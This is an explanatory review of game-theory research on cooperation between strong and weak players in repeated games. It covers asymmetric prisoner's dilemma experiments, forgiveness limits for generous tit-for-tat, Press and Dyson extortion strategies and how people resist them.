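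All these players have a threshold of 0.5, whether their partner plays tit-for-tat or never forgives, so the inequality shouldn't have made anyone harder to keep cooperating. Yet people cooperated in 70% of their moves when both had the low payoffs, 59% when both had the high ones, and only 39% when the payoffs were unequal. (In theory, selfish players who know which round is the last should never cooperate at all, but in every group cooperation broke down only in the last few rounds.)

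The worse-paid players seem to have been more responsible for the lack of cooperation in unequal pairs. Mutual cooperation broke down eleven times in these pairs, and the worse-paid player was the one who defected in nine of those cases. After both had defected, the better-paid players tried cooperating 28 times and the worse-paid players 11 times. These counts come from nine pairs, and the difference between 28 and 11 isn't statistically significant. The overall gap in cooperation between the unequal pairs and those with equal high payoffs isn't clear-cut either. Once they reached mutual cooperation, the unequal pairs maintained it about as well as the high-payoff pairs, but they reached it much less often.

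Beckenkamp and colleagues suggest that unequal players disagree about what is fair. The better-paid player sees steady mutual cooperation as the natural goal, while the worse-paid player sees defecting occasionally as a way to even out the payoffs. If the better-paid player always cooperated and the other defected every fourth round, both would average 9 points a round, but no pair managed this. One pair took turns defecting for the last 20 rounds, which gave the better-paid player an average of 9 points a round and the other 6, less than the 12 and 8 they would have had by cooperating.

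Beckenkamp and colleagues review earlier experiments that had similar results. Sheposh and Gallo (1973) had 80 people play 50 rounds for money and tripled one player's payoffs in some of the pairs. Cooperation was 39% in the equal pairs and 31% in the unequal ones, where the worse-paid players cooperated 25% of the time and the better-paid ones 37%. Talley (1974) found that telling people each other's payoffs increased cooperation between equals and reduced it between unequals. This is hard to explain by patience, because a player's threshold depends only on their own payoffs, but easy to explain if people mind being paid less. However, Schellenberg (1964) doubled one player's payoffs and found no significant difference when real people played each other. Colnaghi and colleagues cite Beckenkamp's and Sheposh and Gallo's experiments, along with one by Ahn and colleagues (2007), as evidence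 that asymmetry destabilises cooperation. The first two do show this, but they don't test the patience threshold, which was the same for both players.

Two other studies in the same review used payoffs that do give the players different thresholds. McKeown and colleagues (1967) had people play 100 rounds against a programmed opponent. Players in both positions got 100 for mutual cooperation, but for mutual defection the strong player got 50 and the weak player got −150. Murnighan, King and Schoumaker (1990) ran several unequal games with groups of students who could exchange messages and didn't know when the game would end. In one game, the side with the higher payoffs got 24 points for mutual cooperation and 22 for mutual defection, while the other side got 22 and 4. Both sides got 40 for defecting on a cooperator.

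| Experiment | Better-paid player's threshold | Worse-paid player's threshold | Who cooperated less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beckenkamp and colleagues | 0.50 | 0.50 | Worse-paid, slightly |
| Sheposh and Gallo | same as partner's | same as partner's | Worse-paid |
| McKeown and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.04 | Better-paid |
| Murnighan and colleagues, three games | 0.63 to 0.89 | 0.44 to 0.60 | Better-paid |

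When the thresholds were equal, the worse-paid players cooperated less. When the better-paid players had the higher threshold, they cooperated less, defecting 55% of the time in Murnighan's three games, compared with 45% for the other side. This suggests that both patience and resentment matter, but the evidence comes from a few old studies that differ in many other ways. McKeown's participants, for instance, always played the weak position first, so they may simply have become less cooperative over time. In Colnaghi and colleagues' game, the strong player has both the higher threshold and the lower payoff from mutual cooperation, so people in that position may defect even more readily than the threshold implies.

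A much larger experiment supports the part about patience. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, had 550 people play a two-player public goods game for at least 20 rounds. If both players contributed everything, they ended up with the same payoff, however unequal they were at the start. Players with equal endowments of 24 points and equal productivity contributed about 70% of what they had, and their threshold for full cooperation was 0.25. Contributions were lower when one player had 36 points and the other 12. The richer player then loses a net 7.2 points by contributing everything and gains 9.6 from the other's full contribution, so that player's threshold is 0.75.

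Contributions were lowest, at about 55%, when the richer player was also the less productive one. However patient such a player is, they have no reason to contribute their whole endowment, although they can still gain by contributing part of it. When the richer player was the more productive one, contributions were again about 70%, and the pairs gained more than in any other condition.

Wang and colleagues also had 554 people play a version in which both players got a fixed reward if their combined contributions reached a target. Players in this version don't need the threat of retaliation to contribute, but they have to agree on how much each will contribute. Unequal endowments reduced the pair's total payoff even when the richer player was the more productive. Wang and colleagues think the richer player may favor contributing equal amounts, and the poorer one equal proportions of their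 endowments.

Talking seems to help people agree. In a follow-up by Murnighan and King (1992), the worse-paid player's threshold was 0.8, yet players who could communicate cooperated 64% of the time over the first eight rounds, and 84% over rounds three to eight. Without communication, cooperation was rare. In a wider set of unequal games, most of which weren't true prisoner's dilemmas, players who could talk often worked out a pattern in which one always cooperated and the other defected at regular intervals. These patterns were hard to discover but stable once in place. Lave (1965) allowed no communication, and most pairs failed to understand each other's signals. But one pair found that they could earn equal amounts if both cooperated for five rounds and the worse-paid player defected in the sixth.

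### Simulations in which strength helps

*Asymmetric Power Among Agents and the Generation and Maintenance of Cooperation in International Relations* (Majeski, 2004) seems to reach the opposite conclusion to that of Colnaghi and colleagues. Majeski simulates states on a grid of 400 cells, where each state plays a prisoner's dilemma with its immediate neighbours, with payoffs of 3, 1, −1 and −3. A state that runs out of points dies, and one that collects enough creates a new state, usually with the same strategy. Majeski tests whether cooperation can spread by placing ten cooperative states among fifty that always defect.

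Ten states playing tit-for-tat took over in all five runs without any special power, so power could not improve their result. Ten states that always cooperated did not take over in any of their five runs. Majeski then gave these unconditional cooperators one of two advantages and ran each version ten times. When they received an extra point from every game, whatever the outcome, they took over in two runs, and cooperation later collapsed at least once in both. When they could instead refuse to play a less wealthy neighbour that had defected in three of their last six games, they took over in seven runs, and in two of those cooperation never collapsed.

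The extra point doesn't change anyone's patience threshold, because it adds the same amount to T, R, P and S. It helps only by keeping alive cooperators who would never have defected. Colnaghi and colleagues ask whether a strong player who is free to defect has a reason to cooperate, while Majeski asks whether committed cooperators do better if they are strong. Their answers can both be right, because being able to leave gives the employer in the earlier example less reason to cooperate but lets a state that never retaliates escape from exploiters. Majeski gave power only to the cooperators, so the simulations don't show what would happen if defectors had it.

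Guo, Shen and colleagues (2023) find in *Complex Pathways to Cooperation Emergent from Asymmetry in Heterogeneous Populations* that a mixture of strong and weak players can be more cooperative than a population of either alone. But they call a player strong if that player gains more from cooperation, which makes their strong players more like the weak ones in Colnaghi and colleagues' game. A cooperator produces a benefit for both players but loses 1 unit of payoff, or half a unit if both cooperate. For a player whose benefit is between 0.5 and 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the benefit is above 1, it is a snowdrift game, in which a player facing a defector does better by cooperating than by defecting. Two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift are in this position if each would rather shovel alone than stay there all night.

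The players in Guo and colleagues' model ignore earlier rounds when they play, so they don't use tit-for-tat. They tend to copy others who have earned more. When anyone can meet anyone, defection takes over if the strong players are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the strong players are in a snowdrift game, cooperation increases with their share of the population.

On a grid where players meet only their four neighbours, the mix of strong and weak players matters more. In one example, the benefit is 0.85 for weak players and 1.7 for strong ones. Cooperation dies out if all the players are weak, and about half the players cooperate if all are strong. When about half the population is strong and half is weak, most players of both types cooperate, because weak players separate strong defectors from the clusters of cooperators they would otherwise exploit. This protection comes from the players'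 positions on the grid, so it doesn't depend on patience or retaliation.

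## Should tit-for-tat treat strong and weak opponents differently?

A player who can tell how strong a partner is could play tit-for-tat with some partners and defect against the rest. Colnaghi and colleagues test whether this benefits the player. A strong player is again one whose help is worth more, but no player in this model is permanently strong or weak. Half of a player's partners are equals, a quarter are stronger and a quarter are weaker.

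Each strategy in the test specifies how to play against equals, stronger partners and weaker partners, in that order. Against each type, the player either uses tit-for-tat (C) or always defects (D). The Opportunist, for example, is (C, C, D). Of the eight possible strategies, only (C, C, C) and (D, D, D) are power-independent.

The table shows when each strategy is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can displace it once everybody uses it. The values of w follow from the model's payoffs with b = 1, c = 0.4 and α = 0.5. The last column is for the snowdrift game, discussed below.

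| Strategy | Equals | Stronger | Weaker | Stable in the prisoner's dilemma | Stable in the snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (C, C, C) | tit-for-tat | tit-for-tat | tit-for-tat | w above 0.8 | w above 0.8 |
| (C, C, D) | tit-for-tat | tit-for-tat | defect | never | w from 0.4 to 0.8 |
| (C, D, C) | tit-for-tat | defect | tit-for-tat | never | never |
| (C, D, D) | tit-for-tat | defect | defect | w above 0.4 | never |
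| (D, C, C) | defect | tit-for-tat | tit-for-tat | w above 0.8 | never |
| (D, C, D) | defect | tit-for-tat | defect | never | never |
| (D, D, C) | defect | defect | tit-for-tat | never | never |
| (D, D, D) | defect | defect | defect | always | never |

Two power-contingent strategies are stable in the prisoner's dilemma, but both treat stronger and weaker partners alike and treat only equals differently. The other four can't be stable. If the strong always defect on the weak, a weak player who opens with cooperation loses 0.4 and gets nothing back, so the weak do better by defecting too. Likewise, if the weak always defect on the strong, the strong do better by defecting.

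Colnaghi and colleagues attribute this to how discriminating strategies fare against themselves. When two Opportunists meet as unequals, the weak one cooperates and gets −0.4, while the strong one defects and gets 0.5. From then on, both defect and get nothing. At w = 0.9, two players using (C, C, C) can expect ten rounds of cooperation, worth 11 points to the weak one and 1 point to the strong one. Averaged over the two positions, (C, C, C) earns 6 points and Opportunist earns 0.05.

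An Opportunist can still do well while it is rare. At w = 0.7, a strong player can expect 0.33 points from cooperating with a weak one and gets 0.5 by defecting, so the first Opportunist among reciprocators comes out ahead. As Opportunists become common, weak players meet more partners who take their help and return none. The strategy (C, D, D), which refuses from the start, then does better still, and only equals cooperate.

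A stable strategy may never become common, so Colnaghi and colleagues also calculate how much time a population of 500 would spend using each strategy if successful players leave more successors but chance plays a part. In this model, new strategies appear so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives. With the same values of b, c and α, the power-independent strategies win for almost all values of w: constant defection dominates when w is low and (C, C, C) when w is high. (C, D, D) leads only in a narrow range in between, and (D, C, C) never leads.

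When only (C, C, C) and (D, D, D) compete, α makes no difference. Everyone is strong as often as weak, so the smaller help from weak partners and the larger help from strong ones average out to b. Colnaghi and colleagues nevertheless find less cooperation as α rises, which must be because greater inequality helps the discriminating strategies compete.

Part of the Opportunist's trouble is that positions change, so a player who exploits the weak now may later be another Opportunist's weak partner. A player who was always strong wouldn't face that risk, and with these numbers should defect on the weak whenever w is below 0.8, the threshold for fixed unequals.

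### When exploiting the weak can win

Cooperating is the best reply to a defector in the snowdrift game, where two stranded drivers each get b if either of them clears the road. Shovelling takes 2c off a driver's payoff if he works alone, or c off each driver's if both work. With b = 1 and c = 0.4, each gets 0.6 if both work. If only one works, the worker gets 0.2 and the other gets 1, and if neither does, both get nothing. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) gives the ranking as T > R > S > P, which is the prisoner's dilemma ranking with S and P swapped.

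In the unequal version, the strong player is the one who passes on more of the benefit and keeps less. At α = 0.5, an open road is worth 1.5 to the weak player and 0.5 to the strong one. Each cell lists the strong player's payoff first.

| | Weak player cooperates | Weak player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong player cooperates** | 0.1, 1.1 | −0.3, 1.5 |
| **Strong player defects** | 0.5, 0.7 | 0, 0 |

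The weak player gets 0.7 by doing all the work, which is much better than nothing. Two Opportunists who meet as unequals therefore earn 1.2 points between them in the first round, as much as two cooperators would. In the prisoner's dilemma they earned 0.1. The weak one then stops helping, because tit-for-tat copies the strong one's defection, and neither gets anything after that. If w is low, they lose little, because few further rounds would have followed.

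So the Opportunist beats both power-independent strategies in the snowdrift game when w is low, and (C, C, C) overtakes it as w rises. Colnaghi and colleagues explain that a weak player can bear the cost because others will bear it when that player is strong. But the weak player in the table would do better by working alone even without that prospect. Someone who was always weak would have the same reason to work alone, but others would never bear the cost in return.

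### What a mistake does to tit-for-tat

None of the eight strategies is patient with the weak and strict with the strong. Players either play tit-for-tat or always defect, so they can't forgive a weak partner more readily or retaliate twice against a strong one. Players also never make mistakes, so two reciprocators never have anything to forgive. Colnaghi and colleagues left out other strategies because, without mistakes, no cooperative strategy can displace constant defection if tit-for-tat can't. They accept that tit-for-tat may not be the best way to sustain cooperation once it exists, and suggest forgiving versions of it for later work.

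A single mistake can disrupt cooperation between two tit-for-tat players. If Ann and Bob both play tit-for-tat and Ann defects by accident, Bob defects in the next round while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. They then swap moves every round until another accident occurs. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that accidents drastically worsen tit-for-tat's results, however rare they are. In a long enough game, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time.

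Molander's remedy is some unconditional generosity, which needn't leave a player open to exploitation. The usual form is generous tit-for-tat. It always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and after a defection it cooperates with a fixed probability g. At g = 0 it is ordinary tit-for-tat, and at g = 1 it never retaliates.

*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) recounts an earlier simulation that began with a hundred strategies of this general type, all equally common. The ones closest to constant defection spread first and seemed about to take over. A near-copy of tit-for-tat then gained ground, and much later generous tit-for-tat replaced it and every other strategy. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) studies a version where players take turns and sometimes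 make mistakes. It likewise found that a forgiving strategy makes up most of the population when cooperation survives. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar also recommend generosity in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, after finding in experiments with people that accidents reduced cooperation with a partner who played strict tit-for-tat.

All these players were forgiving equals. Between unequals, the amount that each can safely forgive is different.

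### How much each player can forgive

Let B be what a player's help is worth to the partner. A partner who defects saves c. If there is another round, which happens with probability w, the partner's chance of receiving help in it falls from 1 to g, an average loss of (1 − g)B. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

c ≤ w(1 − g)B, which means g ≤ 1 − c/(wB).

The player's reply depends only on the partner's last move, so the same calculation applies to every later defection. For equal players who never stop meeting, the limit becomes 1 − c/b, as given in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024).

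In the unequal donation game, B is (1 + α)b when the strong player forgives and (1 − α)b when the weak player forgives. With b = 1 and c = 0.4, the limits are as follows.

| α | Strong forgives weak, w near 1 | Weak forgives strong, w near 1 | Strong forgives weak, w = 0.9 | Weak forgives strong, w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 56% | 56% |
| 0.25 | 68% | 47% | 64% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 20% | 70% | 11% |
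| 0.6 | 75% | 0% | 72% | none works |

At α = 0.5, a strong player can let nearly three quarters of a weak partner's defections pass, while a weak player can let only one in five of a strong partner's pass. The strong player's help is worth so much that even a small chance of losing it deters defection. The weak player has less to withhold, so it must withhold it more reliably. In the bottom right corner, even retaliating every time isn't enough, because w has fallen below the strong player's threshold for cooperating at all. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues write in *Social dilemmas among unequals* that reciprocity needs players equal enough to face similar consequences. The weak player's column shows that the room for forgiveness runs out before cooperation becomes impossible.

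The strong player's forgiveness matters much more than the weak player's. The textbook chapter *Direct Reciprocity* gives formulas for how often two such players cooperate in the long run. The next table applies them to the game with α = 0.5, assuming each player accidentally makes the wrong move one time in a hundred. These accidents lower the weak player's limit to about 18%, so the table uses 15% for the weak player and 70% for the strong one.

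| Strong player forgives | Weak player forgives | Moves that are cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0% | 15% | 90% |
| 15% | 15% | 94% |
| 70% | 0% | 98% |
| 70% | 15% | 98% |

One forgiving player is enough to end a cycle of retaliation, and once the strong player forgives, forgiveness by the weak player adds almost nothing. The strong player also benefits from forgiving. If the weak player retaliates against every defection, forgiving 70% of the weak player's defections raises the strong player's average from 0.05 to 0.09 points a round, compared with 0.1 under uninterrupted cooperation.

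The third row shows the effect of applying one rule to everybody. A player who is sometimes strong and sometimes weak, and who forgives all partners equally, has to keep to the lower limit or strong partners will take advantage. If that player's partners do the same, they cooperate 94% of the time, compared with 98% when they forgive according to their position. The gain is small, but it favours a power-contingent strategy, and Colnaghi and colleagues' test couldn't have revealed it.

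Forgiving the weak more readily avoids the trouble that discriminating strategies have against copies of themselves, because two players with this policy both behave exactly like (C, C, C) until one of them defects. The policy also gives no one a reason to open differently with strong and weak partners. When w is high enough for both players to cooperate, a player who defects on the first move saves 0.4 but loses more than that in later help, whether the partner is strong or weak.

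### Patience and strictness

The limit applies to random forgiveness. Tit for Two Tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a weak partner can defect every second round without being punished, however much the strong player's help is worth.

A player with a longer memory can be patient without offering that opening. Glynatsi and colleagues study strategies that count how often the other player defected in the last n rounds. For an endless donation game between equals, they prove that each counted defection must lower the chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb). This condition depends only on what the other player gains and loses, so B can replace b when the players are unequal. If both players remember two rounds and α is 0.5, the strong player can cooperate at most 87% of the time after one defection and 73% after two, while the limits for the weak player are 60% and 20%.

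With a ten-round memory, the weak player needs to withhold help only 8% of the time after a single defection. Over those ten rounds, the strong partner loses 10 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.4 points on average, the same amount it saved by defecting. A longer memory spreads the same total penalty over more rounds. If the game may end early, later penalties count for less, so the player has to withhold help more often.

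Answering a strong player's defection with two of one's own is harder to justify. In the donation game, tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation at any w at which permanent retaliation can, so a second defection doesn't make cooperation possible at any lower w, and it makes every accidental defection more harmful. In other prisoner's dilemmas it can help. With Axelrod's payoffs, answering with two defections stops a partner from profiting by alternating between defection and cooperation, which lowers the threshold for w from 2/3 to 1/2. But Axelrod's payoffs are the same for both players, so this is a reason to be stricter with any partner, strong or weak, when w is between 1/2 and 2/3.

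A player may also want to forgive less than the limit allows. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity and requires stronger levels of forgiveness* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) studies people who play with several partners at once and sometimes respond to one partner based on what another did. It places one constant defector among 24 reciprocators on a grid, with b = 3 and c = 1. If the reciprocators play strict tit-for-tat, defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour until nobody cooperates. If they forgive a third of defections, only the players next to the defector suffer much. But forgiveness also helps the defector, and when mix-ups are very common, the most robust level of forgiveness starts to fall again. The players in this model are equals. In the unequal game, if a weak partner always defects, a strong player who forgives 70% of those defections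 gives the partner help worth 1.05 points a round and loses 0.28 points a round.

With α = 0.5, steady cooperation brings the weak player 1.1 points a round and the strong player 0.1, so a patient strong player preserves an arrangement that already favours the weak one. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) separates two aims that coincide between equals. One is to give both players the same payoff, and the other, which it calls fairness, is to keep their payoffs in the proportion that mutual cooperation would produce, here eleven to one. Tit-for-tat equalises payoffs in the ordinary donation game, but the two aims differ when costs and benefits are unequal. A strong player who wanted equal payoffs would have to help less often or ask for something extra in return, and being more or less forgiving after accidents does neither.

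### Other kinds of strength

In its general form, the limit depends on how much the partner saves by defecting and how much the partner then stands to lose. So whether a player should be more patient with the weak depends on why they are weak.

If the strong player loses less by helping, the advice reverses, and the weak player can be the more lenient one. Suppose each player's help gives the other 1 point, and the strong player loses 0.2 points by helping while the weak player loses 0.4. With w near 1, the weak player can forgive up to 80% of the strong player's defections, because the strong player gains so little by defecting. The strong player can forgive only 60% of the weak player's.

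A good alternative has the opposite effect. Suppose helping takes 0.4 points from the helper, whether employer or worker, and gives the other 1 point, but the employer can get 0.3 elsewhere whenever the worker refuses. The employer then loses only 0.7 points from a refusal, so the worker can forgive at most 43% of the employer's defections, while the employer can forgive up to 60% of the worker's. Larger stakes alone don't change these limits, just as they don't change the patience thresholds.

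These calculations assume that defecting saves the same amount whatever the other player does, which is true in the donation game but not in the snowdrift game or Axelrod's payoff table. Hübner and colleagues prove that reciprocity can sustain the best joint outcome in all two-player social dilemmas between equals, given enough repetition. But outside the donation game, the forgiving strategies they use generally have to depend on both players' last moves, so a single probability of forgiving isn't enough.

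Forgiveness also doesn't protect a player against an opponent strong enough to end the game with one defection, because there are no later rounds in which to withhold cooperation. An opponent who is good at prediction is less of a threat. Even an opponent who knows exactly how often the player forgives gains nothing by defecting, as long as the player stays within the limit and chooses at random. But one who could foresee which particular defections the player would forgive could save c each time without retaliation.

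## Can a strong player extort a weak one, and how can the weak one resist?

A player can exploit a partner and still leave the partner better off cooperating than defecting. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that in a long repeated game one player can claim most of the gains from cooperation, whatever strategy the other uses. Either player can do this, even when both have the same payoffs. Here, a strong player is one who can hold to a demand longer than the other or find another partner.

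### How an extortion strategy works

The extortioner looks only at the previous round and cooperates with a different probability after each of its four possible outcomes. The table gives Press and Dyson's example for Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It also shows how much each player's payoff exceeded 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Extortioner's points above 1 | Partner's points above 1 | Extortioner's minus three times partner's |
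|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 22/26 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 13/26 | −1 | 4 | −13 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a long game, the extortioner must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. It switches to defection after 4/26 of the rounds in which both cooperated and 13/26 of those in which only it cooperated. It switches back after 7/26 of the rounds in which only the partner cooperated. These are the numbers in the last column, divided by 26. Since the switches balance, the last column must average zero over the whole game, which means that

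extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (partner's average − 1).

The partner's strategy affects how often each outcome occurs, but it can't change this relation. The 3 is the extortion factor, and a player can choose any factor above 1 by changing the probabilities.

If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73 points, while the partner averages 1.91. If the partner cooperates at random in half the rounds, the extortioner averages 2.56 and the partner 1.52. If the partner always defects, both get 1. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, although the extortioner gains three times as much from this.

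Press and Dyson prove that a partner gains no advantage from remembering more than the last round. They also simulated partners who made small changes to their strategy whenever this raised their own score. Against an extortion factor of 5, every partner ended up giving the extortioner its maximum of 3.94 points while getting 1.59.

Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family, with a factor of 1, so it keeps the two players' averages equal. When it meets the extortioner in the table, its relation and the extortioner's can both hold only if each player averages 1. The extortioner sooner or later defects on a cooperator, tit-for-tat copies the defection, and once both defect in the same round, neither cooperates again. A tit-for-tat player can't be exploited for long, but gets 0.91 points a round less than one who always cooperates. Wang and Lin (2020) prove in *Nice Invincible Strategy for the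 Average-Payoff IPD* that no opponent can average more than an extortioner does in a game with payoffs like Axelrod's.

When payoffs are unequal, the strong player could use the same technique to make them equal. In the unequal donation game with b = 1, c = 0.4 and α = 0.5, mutual cooperation gives the strong player 0.1 points a round and the weak one 1.1. If the strong player chose probabilities of helping that keep the two averages the same, the weak player would still do best by always cooperating. The strong player would then help in about 47% of rounds, and each would get about 0.31 points a round. Someone who saw only their moves might think the strong player was extorting the weak one, even though their average payoffs were equal.

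### Refusing to adapt

A partner who thinks the extortioner might change its strategy has a reason to refuse. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something and the other either accepts or refuses, which leaves both worse off. The table shows what each side loses per round if the partner always defects instead of always cooperating.

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's average if the partner gives in | Partner's average if it gives in | Extortioner's loss if the partner refuses | Partner's loss if it refuses |
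|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.94 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 3.13 | 0.31 |

The greedier the extortioner, the less the partner loses by refusing. Refusal also hurts the extortioner more than the partner, because the extortioner's loss is always the partner's loss multiplied by the extortion factor.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested whether people refuse to give in to extortion. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing what kind of opponent they had. Half faced an extortionate program, with an extortion factor of 3 or 1.5. The others faced a generous program, which never earned more on average than its partner but gave similar incentives to cooperate. Against either program,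 a person would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

People cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extortioners and 68% against the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one person in thirty facing a generous program. The extortioners still earned more than their human partners, but at €0.19 to €0.21 a round they earned less than the generous programs, which made about €0.24.

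Against the program with a factor of 3, people who cooperated in one fewer round out of every ten lost about €0.011 a round, and the program lost €0.029. The program's loss was about 2.6 times theirs, while theory predicts 3 times. Players may not have calculated these losses. They usually cooperated after the program cooperated and defected after it defected, which is enough to resist an extortioner. But more than half said afterwards that they had cared about equality.

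The people in this experiment could still hope that their opponent would relent. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016), Xu, Zhou and colleagues told people that they were playing a computer and ran the game for longer. Once people had learned how the game worked, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. More than half of them averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation. This fits Press and Dyson's remark that resistance is futile if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", though the longer game may also have given people more time to learn what earned them the most.

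If the strong player can still change its mind, it loses points by waiting too. Suppose a weak player facing a factor of 3 defects for ten rounds and the extortioner then agrees to cooperate fully. The weak player has given up about 9 points and gains 1.09 a round from then on, so it recovers the loss in nine rounds. If the weak player gives in after ten rounds instead, the strong player has lost 20 points compared with cooperating fairly from the start. It gains only 0.73 a round from then on, so it needs 28 rounds to recover. A strong player can still come out ahead by waiting if the relationship is long, or if other partners see what happened and give in sooner.

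An outside reward for winning can also make it worthwhile for an extortioner to wait out a partner's resistance. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) describes a 49-round game between students in which one or both could earn a bonus for finishing ahead of the other. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) reports that some partners of players competing for the bonus eventually gave up resisting, though they still defected occasionally, which reduced the extortioners' earnings.

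### When the strong player can replace its partner

Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave one player a way to avoid waiting. They had 167 students play 60 rounds in small groups. They used Axelrod's payoffs in units of ten cents, so players earned €0.30 each for mutual cooperation and €0.10 each for mutual defection. In each round, a "double player" played a separate game with each of two "single players", who didn't play each other.

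In 17 groups, the same three people played throughout. The other 29 groups had a third single player, who sat out and earned nothing. Every ten rounds, the double player could swap one of the two active single players for the inactive one. The players knew the rules and saw everyone's moves, but didn't know how many rounds there would be.

Hilbe and colleagues counted a double player as an extortioner if they met two conditions. They had to cooperate at least 10% less than their partners, and their more cooperative partner had to earn more than their less cooperative one, so that partners gained by giving in. Of the 29 double players who could replace a partner, 13 met both conditions, compared with 1 of the 17 who couldn't. The groups also differed on the first condition alone, which 15 of the 29 met, compared with 3 of the 17.

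| With the power to replace | Double player's cooperation | Single players' cooperation | Double player's earnings per game | Single players' earnings per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 groups with an extortioner | 37% | 59% | €0.271 | €0.161 |
| 16 groups without one | 52% | 52% | €0.221 | €0.221 |

The extortioners got more than half of their earnings by defecting against a cooperator. They answered cooperation with cooperation 43% of the time, while their partners did so 78% of the time. They also cooperated less in the second half of each ten-round block, shortly before their partners faced a decision on who would stay.

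Double players replaced partners who cooperated in no more than half of the rounds 51% of the time, compared with 17% for more cooperative partners. The few single players who tried to resist an extortioner usually lost their places soon afterwards, and their answers to a questionnaire suggested that many later regretted resisting. The least cooperative single player in a group earned €4.59 in total with an extortioner and €7.53 with a double player who wasn't one.

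The power to replace partners makes it harder for a single player to resist extortion. A single player who can't be replaced can always get at least €0.10 a round by defecting, but a double player with the power to replace can reduce that to nothing. A threat to defect is also weaker when someone else is waiting to cooperate. In theory, a double player with this power could defect in almost every round while both partners always cooperated, but none came close. The highest average for any double player was €0.343, and more than half of those with the power to replace didn't become extortioners.

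The experiment doesn't fully separate the power to replace from other advantages. Double players also played twice as many games as single players and may have felt less dependent on any one game. Even without the power to replace, they earned €0.207 per game, while single players earned €0.188. But playing more games can't explain why the groups with replacement had many more extortioners, because double players had two games a round in both versions.

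### Accepting unfair offers only some of the time

A player who refuses every offer it considers unfair loses the gains from cooperation when the other player honestly has a different idea of what is fair, but accepting every such offer encourages everyone to make unfair ones. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggests accepting an unfair deal only if the other player also does worse than under a fair one.

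In Yudkowsky's example, two players who can read each other's source code play four rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 2 and 0. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One player offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in the fourth if the other cooperates every time. The other would then get 9 points, one more than from mutual defection, and the proposer would get 14. Yudkowsky thinks the other should refuse, because otherwise everyone who could read its code would offer it the same deal. For the same reason, it shouldn't accept 11 points if the proposer gets 13. But it can accept 10 if the proposer gets 11, because the proposer would have done better with the fair outcome of 12 each.

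If the proposer insists on a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the weak player can apply the same idea by deciding at random whether to accept. In an online comment, Shlomi explains that the probability of accepting should be just low enough that the proposer expects less than from a fair offer. Suppose the players are dividing 10 points, a fair split is 5 each, and the proposer demands 6. If the weak player accepts slightly less than 5/6 of the time, the proposer averages slightly less than 5. The weak player averages about 3.3, compared with 4 from always accepting and 0 from always refusing.

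The proposer loses by being unfair only if it gets little after a refusal. If it can then get d points elsewhere, and keeps K points when the weak player accepts, being unfair loses it points only when the probability of acceptance is below (5 − d)/(K − d).

| Proposer keeps | Highest acceptance rate if refusal leaves the proposer with 0 | Weak player's average | Highest acceptance rate if refusal leaves the proposer with 4 | Weak player's average |
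|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83% | 3.3 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 7 | 71% | 2.1 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 63% | 1.3 | 25% | 0.5 |
| 9 | 56% | 0.6 | 20% | 0.2 |

A strong player who can wait might also repeat the offer until the weak player accepts. Suppose the strong player keeps 6 points and values points in the next round at 90% of points now. The weak player must then accept each offer less than a third of the time, or the strong player will do better by persisting than by being fair. If the strong player values the next round at 99%, the limit is below 5%. A weak player who is equally patient loses nothing extra by refusing this often. If both players value the next round at 90%, the weak player still averages the equivalent of about 3.3 points today. But if the weak player values it at only 50%, perhaps because it needs the money, while the strong player stays at 90%, the weak player averages 2.

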